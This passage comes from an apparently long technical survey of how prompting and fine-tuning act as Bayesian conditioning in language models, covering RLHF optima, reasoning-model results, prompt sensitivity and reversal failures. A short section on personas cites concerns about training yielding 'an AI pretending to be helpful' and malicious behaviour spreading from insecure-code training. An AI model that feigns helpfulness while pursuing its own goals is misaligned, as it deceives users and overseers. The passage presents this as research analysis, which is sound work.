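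### Using the inferred tasks to find prompts

If a model averages over tasks, we should be able to find good prompts by working with the tasks alone. Baker, Pathak and colleagues tested this in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), using small transformers trained on artificial sources. They sampled many long sequences from the transformer without a prompt and estimated a task from each one. In the coin version, the share of heads in a long sequence gives the bias of an imaginary coin, and the shares across many sequences show the prior probability the model assigns to each bias.

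Their method then searches for a prompt that shifts the weights towards tasks with the desired behaviour, without running the transformer again. On one source, with six-token prompts, a version of the method found the best prompt for producing correctly nested brackets in every run. But a standard method that uses the transformer's gradients at every step did as well or better on the coin source and on brackets with 50-token prompts. The averages over tasks were still enough to predict which prompts would work on real but very small networks.

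Letting a model continue its own output in this way relies on a property that can also serve as a test. If the order of observations doesn't matter, as with coin flips, a Bayes predictor's current prediction must equal the average of its predictions one step later, weighted by the probability of each next observation. A sequence of predictions with this property is a martingale. After three tails, the predictor trained on all biases passes:

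0.2 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 0.2

A model that repeats the previous flip with probability 0.9 fails the test. After tails, it gives heads a probability of 0.1, but the average probability it gives heads on the flip after that is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The model therefore can't be a Bayes predictor for any collection of ordinary coins, though it could be the right predictor for weather that tends to persist. The test is useful for language models because it doesn't require knowing the tasks or their probabilities. Passing it proves much less than failing it, since a model that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 passes without learning anything from the prompt.

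### Comparing large models with an exact reference

For large language models, it is hard to find a problem with an agreed list of tasks. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026), Ozelim and Zenil built one from short computer programs. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a simple five-instruction programming language, and gave shorter programs higher prior probabilities. They could then calculate exactly what a Bayes predictor with that prior would output after any examples.

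They then tested language models in two ways. In one, the prompt showed a hidden program's outputs for certain inputs, and the model had to predict its output for a new input. In the other, the prompt showed the beginning of an output, and the model had to predict whether a 0, a 1 or the end came next. The models were told that a fixed program had produced the data, but not which language it was written in or which programs were more probable.

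The best models answered up to 92 per cent of the questions in the first test correctly, but their probabilities were far from the reference. Ozelim and Zenil compared the models with a "keystroke" rule that picks 0, 1 or the end with equal probability at every step. 45 of the 46 models whose probabilities they could measure were further from the reference than this rule. Larger models gave more correct answers, but their probabilities were not detectably closer to the reference.

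A model could be a perfect Bayes predictor with a different prior, and nothing in the prompt indicated that it should favour short programs in this particular language, so Ozelim and Zenil do not call the models irrational. The reference also predicted the test sequences badly, with an average log loss of 2.65 bits per symbol against 1.59 for the keystroke rule, because the researchers had selected sequences with a balanced range of lengths and complexity. Most of the models' distance from the reference came from predictions about where a sequence would end, which this selection distorted most. But 69 of 80 test runs were further from the reference than the keystroke rule even when the researchers compared only the probabilities of 0 and 1.

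Changes in a model's answer as examples are added give evidence that depends less on the prior. A Bayes predictor can drop a correct answer for a wrong one if a more probable program, not yet ruled out, predicts the wrong one. Once all the remaining programs agree on the answer, it can't change again. The exact reference went from right to wrong 46 times and from wrong to right 406 times. All 46 changes to a wrong answer came with the first or second example, and the reference later returned to the right answer every time. In the language models' runs, extra examples turned right answers into wrong ones 6,545 times and wrong answers into right ones 13,702 times. Of the problems that a model had solved at some point, 24 per cent ended with a wrong answer after eight examples. So many late reversals are hard to reconcile with a steady elimination of programs, though some prior might explain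 any single one.

Ozelim and Zenil also use a bound that holds for every prior. Suppose a Bayes predictor gives the true program probability w before any output, and the program determines every symbol. The predictor must then give the true sequence a probability of at least w, so its total loss can't exceed log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence is. In 86.7 per cent of nearly 24,000 cases, a model's loss exceeded 10 bits. A Bayes predictor could lose that much only if w were below 1/1,024. The test sequences had between three and eight digits, and a predictor that gave all 504 possible sequences of those lengths equal probability would lose just under 9 bits. The models weren't given the range of lengths, so this comparison is somewhat unfair. The sequences are also too short to rule out a Bayes predictor that started with a very low probability for the true program.

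As the next step, Ozelim and Zenil propose telling the models which language and prior the researchers used. This would be a more decisive test because it would separate a model's ability to update from its assumptions about what "a fixed program" means. Fine-tuning may affect both. In the two model families where the researchers could compare versions, the base model was closer to the reference than the instruction-tuned version, but this difference, too, mostly reflects predictions about where a sequence ends.

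## What a prompt asks of a fine-tuned model

The formal claim, that a prompt selects one of the model's own conditional distributions, still holds after fine-tuning. The fidelity claim is harder to state, because after training on rewards there is no collection of texts whose frequencies the model ought to match. Some researchers use the base model as the standard instead. In their view, a fine-tuned model continues a prompt as its base model would if it were also given evidence about which texts people prefer.

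### The optimum of reward training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two texts, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers use its predictions as rewards for training the language model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out a drawback of training on the reward alone. The best strategy is then to write the highest-scoring text every time, even if many others are nearly as good. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If p is the base model, q the model in training, r(x) the reward for text x and β the strength of the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

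(average of r(x) over texts x from q) − β × KL(q ‖ p)

Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible q is

p*(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

Here exp(y) means e to the power y, and Z is the sum of p(x) × exp(r(x) / β) over all texts. To prove this, rearrange the formula to give r(x) = β × log( p*(x) × Z / p(x) ) and substitute that for the reward. The penalty is the average of β × log( q(x) / p(x) ), so p(x) cancels, and what remains is

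β × log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. Since KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, the expression is highest when q = p*.

Suppose the toy model earns a reward of 1 for ending in "coat" and 0 for ending in "hat":

| Text | Base model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.2 | Limit as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun hat | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 |
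| sun coat | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| rain hat | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |
| rain coat | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Before rescaling, the reward multiplies the probability of each "coat" text by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 148 when β is 0.2. The last column is the base model's distribution conditioned on "coat", which is also the limit when β stays fixed and the reward becomes very large. "Rain coat" remains 2.25 times as probable as "sun coat" throughout, as conditioning requires. Without the penalty, nothing would preserve that ratio, because a model that always wrote "sun coat" would get the same reward.

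A user can prompt the optimum like any other distribution. After "sun", the base model gives "coat" a probability of 0.10, and the optimum with β = 1 gives it 0.23.

A reward can also represent graded evidence. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text has some property, and β is 1, then exp(r(x)/β) is that probability. A reward made from the earlier winter classifier would raise the probability of "rain" to 61 per cent, as before. Halving β squares the classifier's scores and raises the figure to 85 per cent, as if a second, independent classifier had given the same scores. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making rewards from the logarithms of people's probability estimates, so that the condition has a clear meaning.

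### What a reward can express

Jermyn argues that fine-tuning can approximate any prompt. A large reward for each correct token in a given position has nearly the same effect as fixing those tokens. In principle, fine-tuning can approximate any other condition too. The reward β × log( t(x) / p(x) ) makes the distribution t the optimum, as long as t gives zero probability to every text that has zero probability under the base model p.

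This generality also makes the result less informative, because any behaviour within the support is optimal for some reward, just as any source fits some list of latent tasks. For example, a fine-tuned toy model that wrote "sun coat" half the time and "rain hat" the other half would be the exact optimum for a reward that multiplied their probabilities by 6.25 and 25. The formula can predict behaviour only if the reward is known independently.

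In practice, Jermyn expects fine-tuning to work for properties that are easy to evaluate and not too rare in the model's output. Training can only reinforce texts the model happens to write, so teaching a model to begin its output with the factors of a large number would take far too many attempts. The optimum's next-token probabilities also depend on the rewards of the texts that could follow each token, and for some rewards no fast model can compute these probabilities.

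Jermyn is more concerned about how a learned condition generalises. If developers reward positive sentiment, the model could treat positive text as evidence that people are kinder than the base model's training data suggested, in which case it should write more about people helping each other. The model could instead treat positive text as evidence of laws that restrict what people may record. It might then write less about people helping each other, since a society with such laws may have little trust.

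An exact Bayesian update would settle this by weighing the two explanations against each other. But developers train on a limited set of prompts, and both explanations may fit the rewards on all of them. For other prompts, the result depends on how the network generalises.

### The conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues give the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" to the idea that RLHF produces a predictive model that implements a particular conditional of the pretrained distribution. They consider it plausible but uncertain. Korbak distinguishes it from his own result in his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). The theorem describes the optimum of an objective, whereas the hypothesis is about the models that training produces in practice. For the theorem to apply to a real model, several conditions have to hold:

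- Training has to converge, or come close, on the kinds of prompts that users send.
- The penalty has to be effective. Developers can also limit divergence by stopping training early. In experiments that Hubinger and colleagues cite, an explicit penalty earned no more true reward than early stopping did. They infer that the choice may matter little in practice, but they don't think the proof covers early stopping.
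- Training must not add support. Softmax gives every text some probability, so this is always true on paper. In practice, it matters whether the fine-tuned model often writes texts that were too rare for anyone to find by sampling from the base model.

Loss of variety is evidence that training has not converged. Hubinger and colleagues note that reward-trained models often produce one successful kind of answer and rarely produce others that are equally good, which wouldn't happen at the optimum. The direction of the KL divergence helps explain this. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to texts that people write, whereas reward training penalises it for writing texts that the target makes improbable, but only lightly for leaving out good ones. With β = 0.2, a toy model that always wrote "rain coat" would score only 0.08 below the optimum, on a scale where "coat"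 earns a reward of 1, so a training run could easily stop there.

Another objection is that, on every training prompt, a model could behave like a conditional while computing something else. A predictive model might earn high rewards at first by predicting a very helpful agent, but Hubinger and colleagues worry that further training could remove everything except the agent's own process for pursuing goals. It may also be simpler for a network to encode a goal and work out what earns reward than to encode a complicated condition. They think penalties and continued pretraining would help by forcing the model to remain a good general predictor.

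Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some findings, such as why the average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

The result also covers only one kind of fine-tuning. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses training on demonstrations that weights some tokens more than others. If the weights come from a frozen model, each token's optimal probability is proportional to its probability in the demonstrations times its probability under the frozen model. If the weights come from the model being trained, the distribution becomes sharper at every step. Suppose two tokens start out equally probable, and 60 per cent of demonstrations use the first. If every step reached its optimum, the first token's probability would be 98 per cent after ten steps and would approach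 100 per cent with more. That limit is not the base model's distribution conditioned on any fixed evidence about the text.

Hu and colleagues' own method uses conditioning to set the weights. They put the correct answer to a problem in the frozen model's prompt and measure the probability the model then assigns to each token of a demonstration. In principle, this applies the exact next-token rule with the answer as the condition, but the model may not update on the answer as Bayes' rule requires.

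### Personas

Many people describe a chatbot as playing a character, or persona, that the base model could already imitate. In the conditioning account, fine-tuning selects this character by making some kinds of writer more probable than others. Wagner and Abend describe this by applying Bayes' rule as in the Bayes predictor, but with kinds of writer, f, in place of tasks.

RLHF changes p(f), the probability of each kind of writer before the model sees a prompt. Examples in a prompt are evidence about the writer because some writers are more likely than others to produce them. When a user prompts a chatbot, training has already made a certain kind of writer probable, and the prompt adds evidence for or against that writer.

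The rewards may not determine which character a fine-tuned model plays. Hubinger and colleagues list several conditions that could result from training a model to be helpful, including "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful". Suppose the base model considers the first nine times as probable as the second, and both characters would give the same answers to every training prompt. Rewards then multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so the odds stay nine to one however long training lasts. Only prompts on which the characters would behave differently can change the odds.

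The earlier results on insecure code fit this account. Insecure code is more probable from a malicious writer than from a careful one, so training on it could make malicious writers more probable everywhere. If a system prompt already calls the assistant malicious, the prompt accounts for the code, and training needs to change p(f) less. This would explain why such prompts kept the bad behaviour from spreading. However, that training used demonstrations, and a network could learn to associate prompts with behaviour without representing a character.

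### Reasoning models and their base models

Reasoning models allow a more direct test of the hypothesis, because developers often train them with a simple known reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimum then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every problem. If this factor is 10, a success rate of 1 per cent in the base model rises to 9 per cent in the trained model, and the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 47 to 99.8 per cent. At the optimum, pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, can't be lower than the base model's for any k.

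In practice it sometimes does. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models eventually overtake their reward-trained versions as the number of attempts grows, as *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) recounts. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. (These figures would fit 20 and 19 problems out of 30, in which case the fall is a single problem.)

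Researchers often cite such results as evidence that reward training only concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already find. The results are also evidence against exact conditioning, which would make rare correct solutions more common. But the test problems usually differ from the training problems, and the theorem doesn't cover generalisation.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. Training compares small groups of attempts at the same problem. If the model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct attempt to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its base distribution on the rarely solved problems and rewarding correct answers only on easier ones. In a study with 3,000 prompts,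 this preserved rare solutions that ordinary training lost.

Other results suggest the opposite. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-weight model that writes formal specifications for programs. After reward training, it solved 96.3 per cent of test problems, while its starting model solved 85.7 per cent within 256 attempts. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on one that the starting model solved. Exact conditioning could produce the same pattern, so these results don't show that training added new solutions. If the starting model produced a correct answer once in a thousand attempts, 256 attempts would miss it 77 per cent of the time. The attempts also used top-p truncation, which removes improbable tokens.

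The earlier work surveyed in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) is similarly divided. Studies that count the problems only a trained model can solve have found almost none, but according to some reports, prolonged training does expand the set of problems a model can solve.

### Where the two models differ

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens responsible for the improvement from reward training. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then let the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This affected about 4 per cent of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain.

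The trained model typically began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with this word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent. This one-word prompt produced a third of the accuracy gain from reward training. The word may be evidence that a careful, step-by-step solution follows.

The later insertions contributed more, and the base model's own tokens couldn't replace them. When Zhang and colleagues kept the "Alright" opening but inserted the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, accuracy was only 14.7 per cent. This fits the exact next-token rule, which changes probabilities only where some candidate tokens are more likely than others to lead to success. It also fits any other training that taught the model a few important decisions.

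The mixture kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone. The trained model had evidently lost some correct solutions that the base model could still reach with a little guidance.

### Sharpening the base distribution

If reward training mainly makes good solutions more probable, careful sampling from the base model might achieve the same effect without training. One candidate is to sample from the power distribution, p(x)^α / Z. Korbak and colleagues' formula gives this distribution as the optimum for the reward β × (α − 1) × log p(x). Sampling from it is therefore like rewarding the base model for writing texts to which it already assigns high probability, whether or not they are correct.

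In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du report that this method performed about as well as reward training and sometimes better. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) takes their results as strong support for the view that the base model already has the abilities attributed to reward training. But when Zhang and colleagues tried the method on AIME, it brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 per cent. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, it improved three base models' scores by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, but reward training was still about 8 to 12 points ahead. Zhang and colleagues' sampler only approximates the power distribution, so a closer approximation might do better.

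Mi and Huang (2026), in *Sampling via Decision-Flow*, instead have the base model write a tree of possible reasoning steps. The method then scores the ends of the branches and uses the scores to choose a path. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 45.6 per cent right with this method and 39.9 per cent after reward training. However, the reward training used mathematics, not science, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model, helped score the branches. The result shows that the base model can write good solutions, but choosing them took information from outside the model.

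Conditioning on correctness requires information about which answers are correct, and the base model's probabilities supply only part of it. In practice, sharpening does not necessarily reduce variety. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* reports that modest fine-tuning towards the power distribution increased pass@k.

### What the output probabilities mean

Even if a fine-tuned model were an exact conditional distribution, users would still need to know what its probabilities are supposed to represent. Wagner and Abend distinguish three possibilities. A completion distribution estimates how texts continue. A response distribution gives the best answer as often as possible. An event distribution gives the probabilities of events in the world.

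Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference between the first two with the words "The keys to the cabinet". A model that estimates how texts continue should give "are" and "is" probabilities that match how often writers use each one there. If a user quotes the same words and asks which word is most likely to come next, the best answer is always "are". Wagner and Abend argue that these results differ because the two prompts set different tasks, whereas some researchers had treated the gap as a flaw in the model.

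The same distinction applies to confidence. Suppose a model's evidence gives a 60 per cent chance that someone was born on a certain date. To be right as often as possible, the model should name that date every time. It would then give that answer with a probability close to 1, although its confidence in the date should be 0.6. Many studies compare these two numbers and conclude that instruction tuning makes models poorly calibrated. Wagner and Abend think the comparison assumes the wrong goal. They recommend asking the model to state a probability in words, although such statements can also be biased.

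### Asking for a random number

When a prompt asks for a random number between 1 and 10, a completion distribution should reflect what people write after such a request, and people do not choose numbers uniformly. In four studies that asked people for a digit from 0 to 9, 28.4 per cent of 1,770 respondents chose 7. A perfect estimate of human answers would therefore favour 7 too.

A user who asks for a random number in a range probably wants the model to choose each number with equal probability. Uniformity is a property of many answers together, so a reward that scores one text at a time can't directly express this request. Such a reward would score every number in the range equally, and a model that always says 7 would get the same full marks as one that varies its answers.

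If all valid numbers earn the same reward, the optimum under the KL penalty keeps the base model's relative probabilities for them. Fine-tuning should therefore make the model answer with a valid number more reliably, without changing which numbers are most likely.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured, without sampling, how likely models are to answer with each whole number in a range. For each number, Ansari added up the probabilities of its usual spellings, each multiplied by the probability that the model would then stop, so that "1" didn't also count the start of "17". Rescaling the results to sum to one gives the model's distribution over valid answers. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model's distribution was further from uniform than the base model's.

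For the range from 1 to 30, the base version of gemma-3-4b had a total variation distance of 0.135 from the uniform distribution. The tuned version gave nearly all the probability to 17, so its distance was 0.966, almost the highest possible. Ansari calculated these figures at temperature 1 without truncation, so the decoding settings didn't cause the difference.

| Numbers | Base models | Tuned models |
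|---|---|---|
| Round numbers inside the range (share of uniform probability) | 0.92 to 1.12 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| First and last numbers (relative to the average number between them) | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.000 to 0.001 |

The tuned models didn't all have the same favourite, but they all tended to avoid round numbers and the ends of the range, perhaps because such numbers look less random. If the people who wrote or rated training answers preferred random-looking numbers, the rewards weren't equal, and the optimum would shift too. Ansari didn't test this explanation.

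These results count against the prediction from equal rewards, but they don't refute the conditioning hypothesis. The tuned models had also learned from demonstrations, and the rewards they received are unknown. Their prompts were chat requests with the start of an answer supplied, while the base models' prompts contained two worked examples, with the answers 4 and 9. The differences in the results are large and consistent enough that the prompts seem unlikely to explain all of them.

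Describing the desired distribution in the prompt can move a model's output further from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which the target was one output 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, or odds of 2.3 to 1. The model's odds were about 665 to 1 without an instruction stating the distribution and about 2.5 million to 1 with one. This would happen if the model treated the stated probabilities as information about which answer was best. In a related test, models told not to use their most likely value avoided it but then concentrated on another.

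Since the models can describe distributions that they can't sample from, a user can ask for the probabilities and have an ordinary program draw the sample.

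## Behaviour that conditioning leaves unexplained

Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly, then gets it wrong when the user replaces a comma with a semicolon. The formal claim that a prompt conditions the model's distribution fits both results, because any text sampled from next-token probabilities is a sample from the model's joint distribution conditioned on the prompt. But the claim would fit any other behaviour too, so on its own it seems to predict nothing about how the chatbot will respond.

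The claim is still useful because it specifies what the program computes, which is the probability of the next token, not the probability that a statement is true or an answer is good. It also shows which sampling problems are hard. Sampling text with a fixed beginning requires no extra work, while sampling text with a fixed ending requires look-ahead probabilities, regardless of how well the model writes. But predicting what a particular model will write requires the fidelity claim or the inference claim, and experiments can contradict both.

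### Where incoherence can appear

A left-to-right model's probabilities for the continuations of a single prefix are always consistent with each other. The toy model writes "hat" with probability 0.74, which is calculated by multiplying the next-token probabilities along each path to "hat" and adding the results, so the two can't conflict. The same is true of any left-to-right model, however inaccurate.

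Inconsistency can appear only between quantities that the chain rule doesn't connect. If a user asks a chatbot how likely a packing list is to include a hat, and it writes "60 per cent", that number is part of a completion of a different prefix from the one that requests a list, so it doesn't have to match the share of the chatbot's own lists that include a hat. The chain rule also doesn't connect a model trained from left to right with one trained from right to left. The informative tests therefore compare answers to different prompts, or models that read text in different orders.

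### Changes of format and wording

Researchers often put a few solved questions in a prompt before the one the model has to answer. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between the solved questions, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test. The gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6 per cent with "@" and 33.0 per cent with "?", but averaged 69.3 per cent over all 30 characters. On a test of common-sense questions, the gap was larger for the 70-billion-weight Llama (40 points) than for the 8-billion one (29 points).

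These models date from 2024, but sensitivity to a prompt's format and wording was found earlier. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that found performance gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. Another study it reviews, of 20 models on 39 tasks, found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models performed best.

An ideal predictor may also respond to punctuation, since punctuation is evidence about where a text came from. Suppose that careful writers answer 80 per cent of the questions correctly and careless ones guess. A predictor that samples its answers would score 78.6 per cent if it put the probability of a careless writer below 3 per cent, and 33.0 per cent if it put that probability at about 85 per cent. To produce both scores, the odds of a careless writer would have to be over 200 times higher after "?" than after "@",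 which is hard to imagine in any collection of texts.

Some separator characters may leave it unclear where one example ends and the next begins. Su and colleagues found that naming the character in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points, which fits this explanation. But the solved questions already showed how the character was used, so an ideal predictor should have gained little from the extra sentence. Su and colleagues also examined attention scores, the weights that a transformer gives to earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In a task of looking up words in a list, good separators raised the scores of the entries the model needed.

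Part of the effect of formatting instructions on accuracy can come from the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks with five families of formatting instruction, and collected 140,000 answers. Differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether the scoring program could parse the answer. A model loses marks when it writes the right answer in a layout the program can't parse.

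Sensitivity also varies with the task. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave models dilemmas about what to deal with first, such as rain falling on an unframed watercolour and on a spaniel in a waterproof coat. Across 262 paraphrased prompts that had passed checks for preserving the original meaning, none of four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it chose the dog or the equivalent option in other dilemmas. An ideal predictor would do the same if the wording carried no evidence, although a stable overall rate can hide individual changes that cancel out.

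### The order of examples

Example order allows a cleaner test because it is easier to say when order should matter. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that a Bayes predictor ignores the order of the examples if they are independent once the task is known. Each task's weight depends on the product of the examples' probabilities under that task, and a product is the same in any order. The proof doesn't apply if someone chose each example in response to the previous ones, or if the task changed along the way, and in those cases order may be evidence.

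Transformers often respond to the order of independent examples, so they aren't exact Bayes predictors. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that they can still come close. Suppose the ideal probability of heads after one head and one tail is 0.5, but a network gives 0.6 after head-tail and 0.4 after tail-head. The KL divergence from the ideal prediction is 0.020 for either order, and zero for the average of the two predictions. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average divergence for single orders always equals the divergence of the averaged prediction plus a nonnegative error from relying on one order, which in this example is the full 0.020.

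Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,200 MMLU questions with eight solved examples in the prompt, arranged in 16 random orders. The probability it gave the correct answer had a typical standard deviation of 0.016 across orders. Averaging the predictions over all the orders lowered the log loss by only 0.0023, from 0.7235. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of those the model was wrong in every order. When the prompt instead contained passages of evidence for answering factual questions, order had a larger effect: relying on one order raised the log loss by 0.104 per token for Qwen and by about a tenth of that for Llama-3.1-8B.

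Chlon and colleagues traced the order effect to the position number that a transformer receives with each token. When they restarted the numbering at every example, the variation between orders on a coin-flip task fell by a factor of about 21. The same change raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66 on a task in which the first example mattered more than the others. Small transformers that they trained without position numbers showed no measurable order effect. Position numbers help when order matters, so a network has to learn when to use them.

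Training can teach a model when the order of examples in its prompt matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, then shuffled the earlier trials in the prompt 50 times. In an odd-one-out task, where the order of trials carries no information, the predictions barely changed. The paper also reports that the models use the order of trials when it helps predict the next choice.

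### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (2023) describes GPT-3 models fine-tuned on invented facts that linked a name to a description, such as the director of an imaginary film. In one run, the smallest model learned statements with the description first. It then gave the correct name 99.9 per cent of the time when given a description, but never gave the correct description when given a name. When the statement was in the prompt instead, the models could reverse it 97 to 100 per cent of the time.

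Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). The model's accuracy on reversals was near zero after fine-tuning, but nearly perfect when the whole training set was in the prompt. The fine-tuned model always chose a wrong name that had appeared after a description in training.

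A model is sometimes right not to reverse a statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". A sparrow is a bird, for example, but a bird need not be a sparrow. But the imaginary film has only one director, so a predictor that inferred the fact behind the statement could use it in both directions. The low training loss doesn't rule out this failure, because it is weak evidence of accuracy after prompts that are rare in the training data.

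The forward statements give the model enough information to answer the reverse question. A program could put every candidate name before "is the director of" and the film's title, then use Bayes' rule to find the most probable name. This amounts to conditioning on later tokens, and with a million candidates it would take about a million evaluations of the network. A user who asks "Who directed it?" expects the network to give the same answer directly from a prefix.

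In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reversal failures come from the meaning of the relation or from the order of the words. They trained small models from scratch on sentences such as "A is the father of B". Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires knowing how "father" and "son" are related, but A still comes before B. The models got over 95 per cent of such questions right under good training conditions. At best, they got about 50 per cent right on questions such as "Who is the father of B?", which ask for the original fact in reverse order. For facts about people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions. Zhu, Liu and colleagues didn't test whether word order also explains reversal failures in models pretrained on ordinary text.

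The explanation therefore has to include how training changes the weights, which the conditioning account takes as given. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that reversal works only if training makes the model predict the entity it will later have to recall. Even then, the network seems to store the two directions as separate entries. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-weight model's success on reversals from near zero to 50 per cent by changing the training data, so left-to-right prediction alone doesn't make the failure inevitable. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out reversals and other inferences from facts in its prompt. Adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data brought accuracy close to what the model achieved with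 the facts in the prompt.

### One text in two orders

A text has the same joint probability whichever end a model starts from. In the toy model, the probability of "rain coat" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 from the left and 0.26 × 0.69 ≈ 0.18 from the right. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove this for every token order and test whether it holds for trained models. They trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, using three model sizes, three token orders (forward, backward and a fixed shuffle) and three random starting points.

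Forward and backward models had very similar perplexities on the same passages, with a correlation above 0.99. But the forward models' were consistently slightly lower, and the gap widened as the models got larger. The shuffled models did far worse than either. Evidence in the wording can't justify these differences, because all the models estimate the probability of the same text, and at most one of two different estimates can be right.

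Luo and colleagues link the differences to attention. Forward and backward models gave extra weight to neighbouring tokens and to the most distant ones, while shuffled models had a different pattern. Order can also change how hard the next token is to compute. For example, multiplying primes is easier than factoring their product, so two orders with equal joint probabilities aren't necessarily equally easy to learn.

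### Probability judgements that conflict

Suppose a prompt contains a news source's record of past reports, and in separate conversations a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful. It also gives a probability that a new report is true, 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. By the law of total probability, the report should be true with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the model answers 0.70 when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measures the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The gap here is 0.42. Near 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

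Potash tested seven models on 90 items of this kind. To check whether the conflicts were just noise, he also asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". A gap that changes sign with the wording mostly cancels out across the wordings, leaving the persistent part.

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
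| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The persistent gap gives more weight to large conflicts, so DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its mean gap. Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap, but more of GLM's comes from unstable answers. Averaging several answers would reduce that part of the gap, but repeating the question wouldn't resolve Gemini's conflicts.

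The gaps were close to zero for artificial problems with every number stated. They were largest when the evidence was in words and the claim combined several smaller claims, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Items with larger gaps also tended to have less accurate direct answers. More reasoning didn't bring more coherence, as the two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer while DeepSeek used 16,900.

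In Ozelim and Zenil's comparison with an exact Bayes predictor, the models might have had a different prior. This test avoids that difficulty because any prior has to satisfy the law of total probability. The persistent gaps are hard to reconcile with ideal inference about the events in question. A question can be evidence in itself, since asking about one possible fault suggests that somebody suspects it. But the models were instructed to use only the information provided, and most of the persistent conflict varied in direction from item to item.

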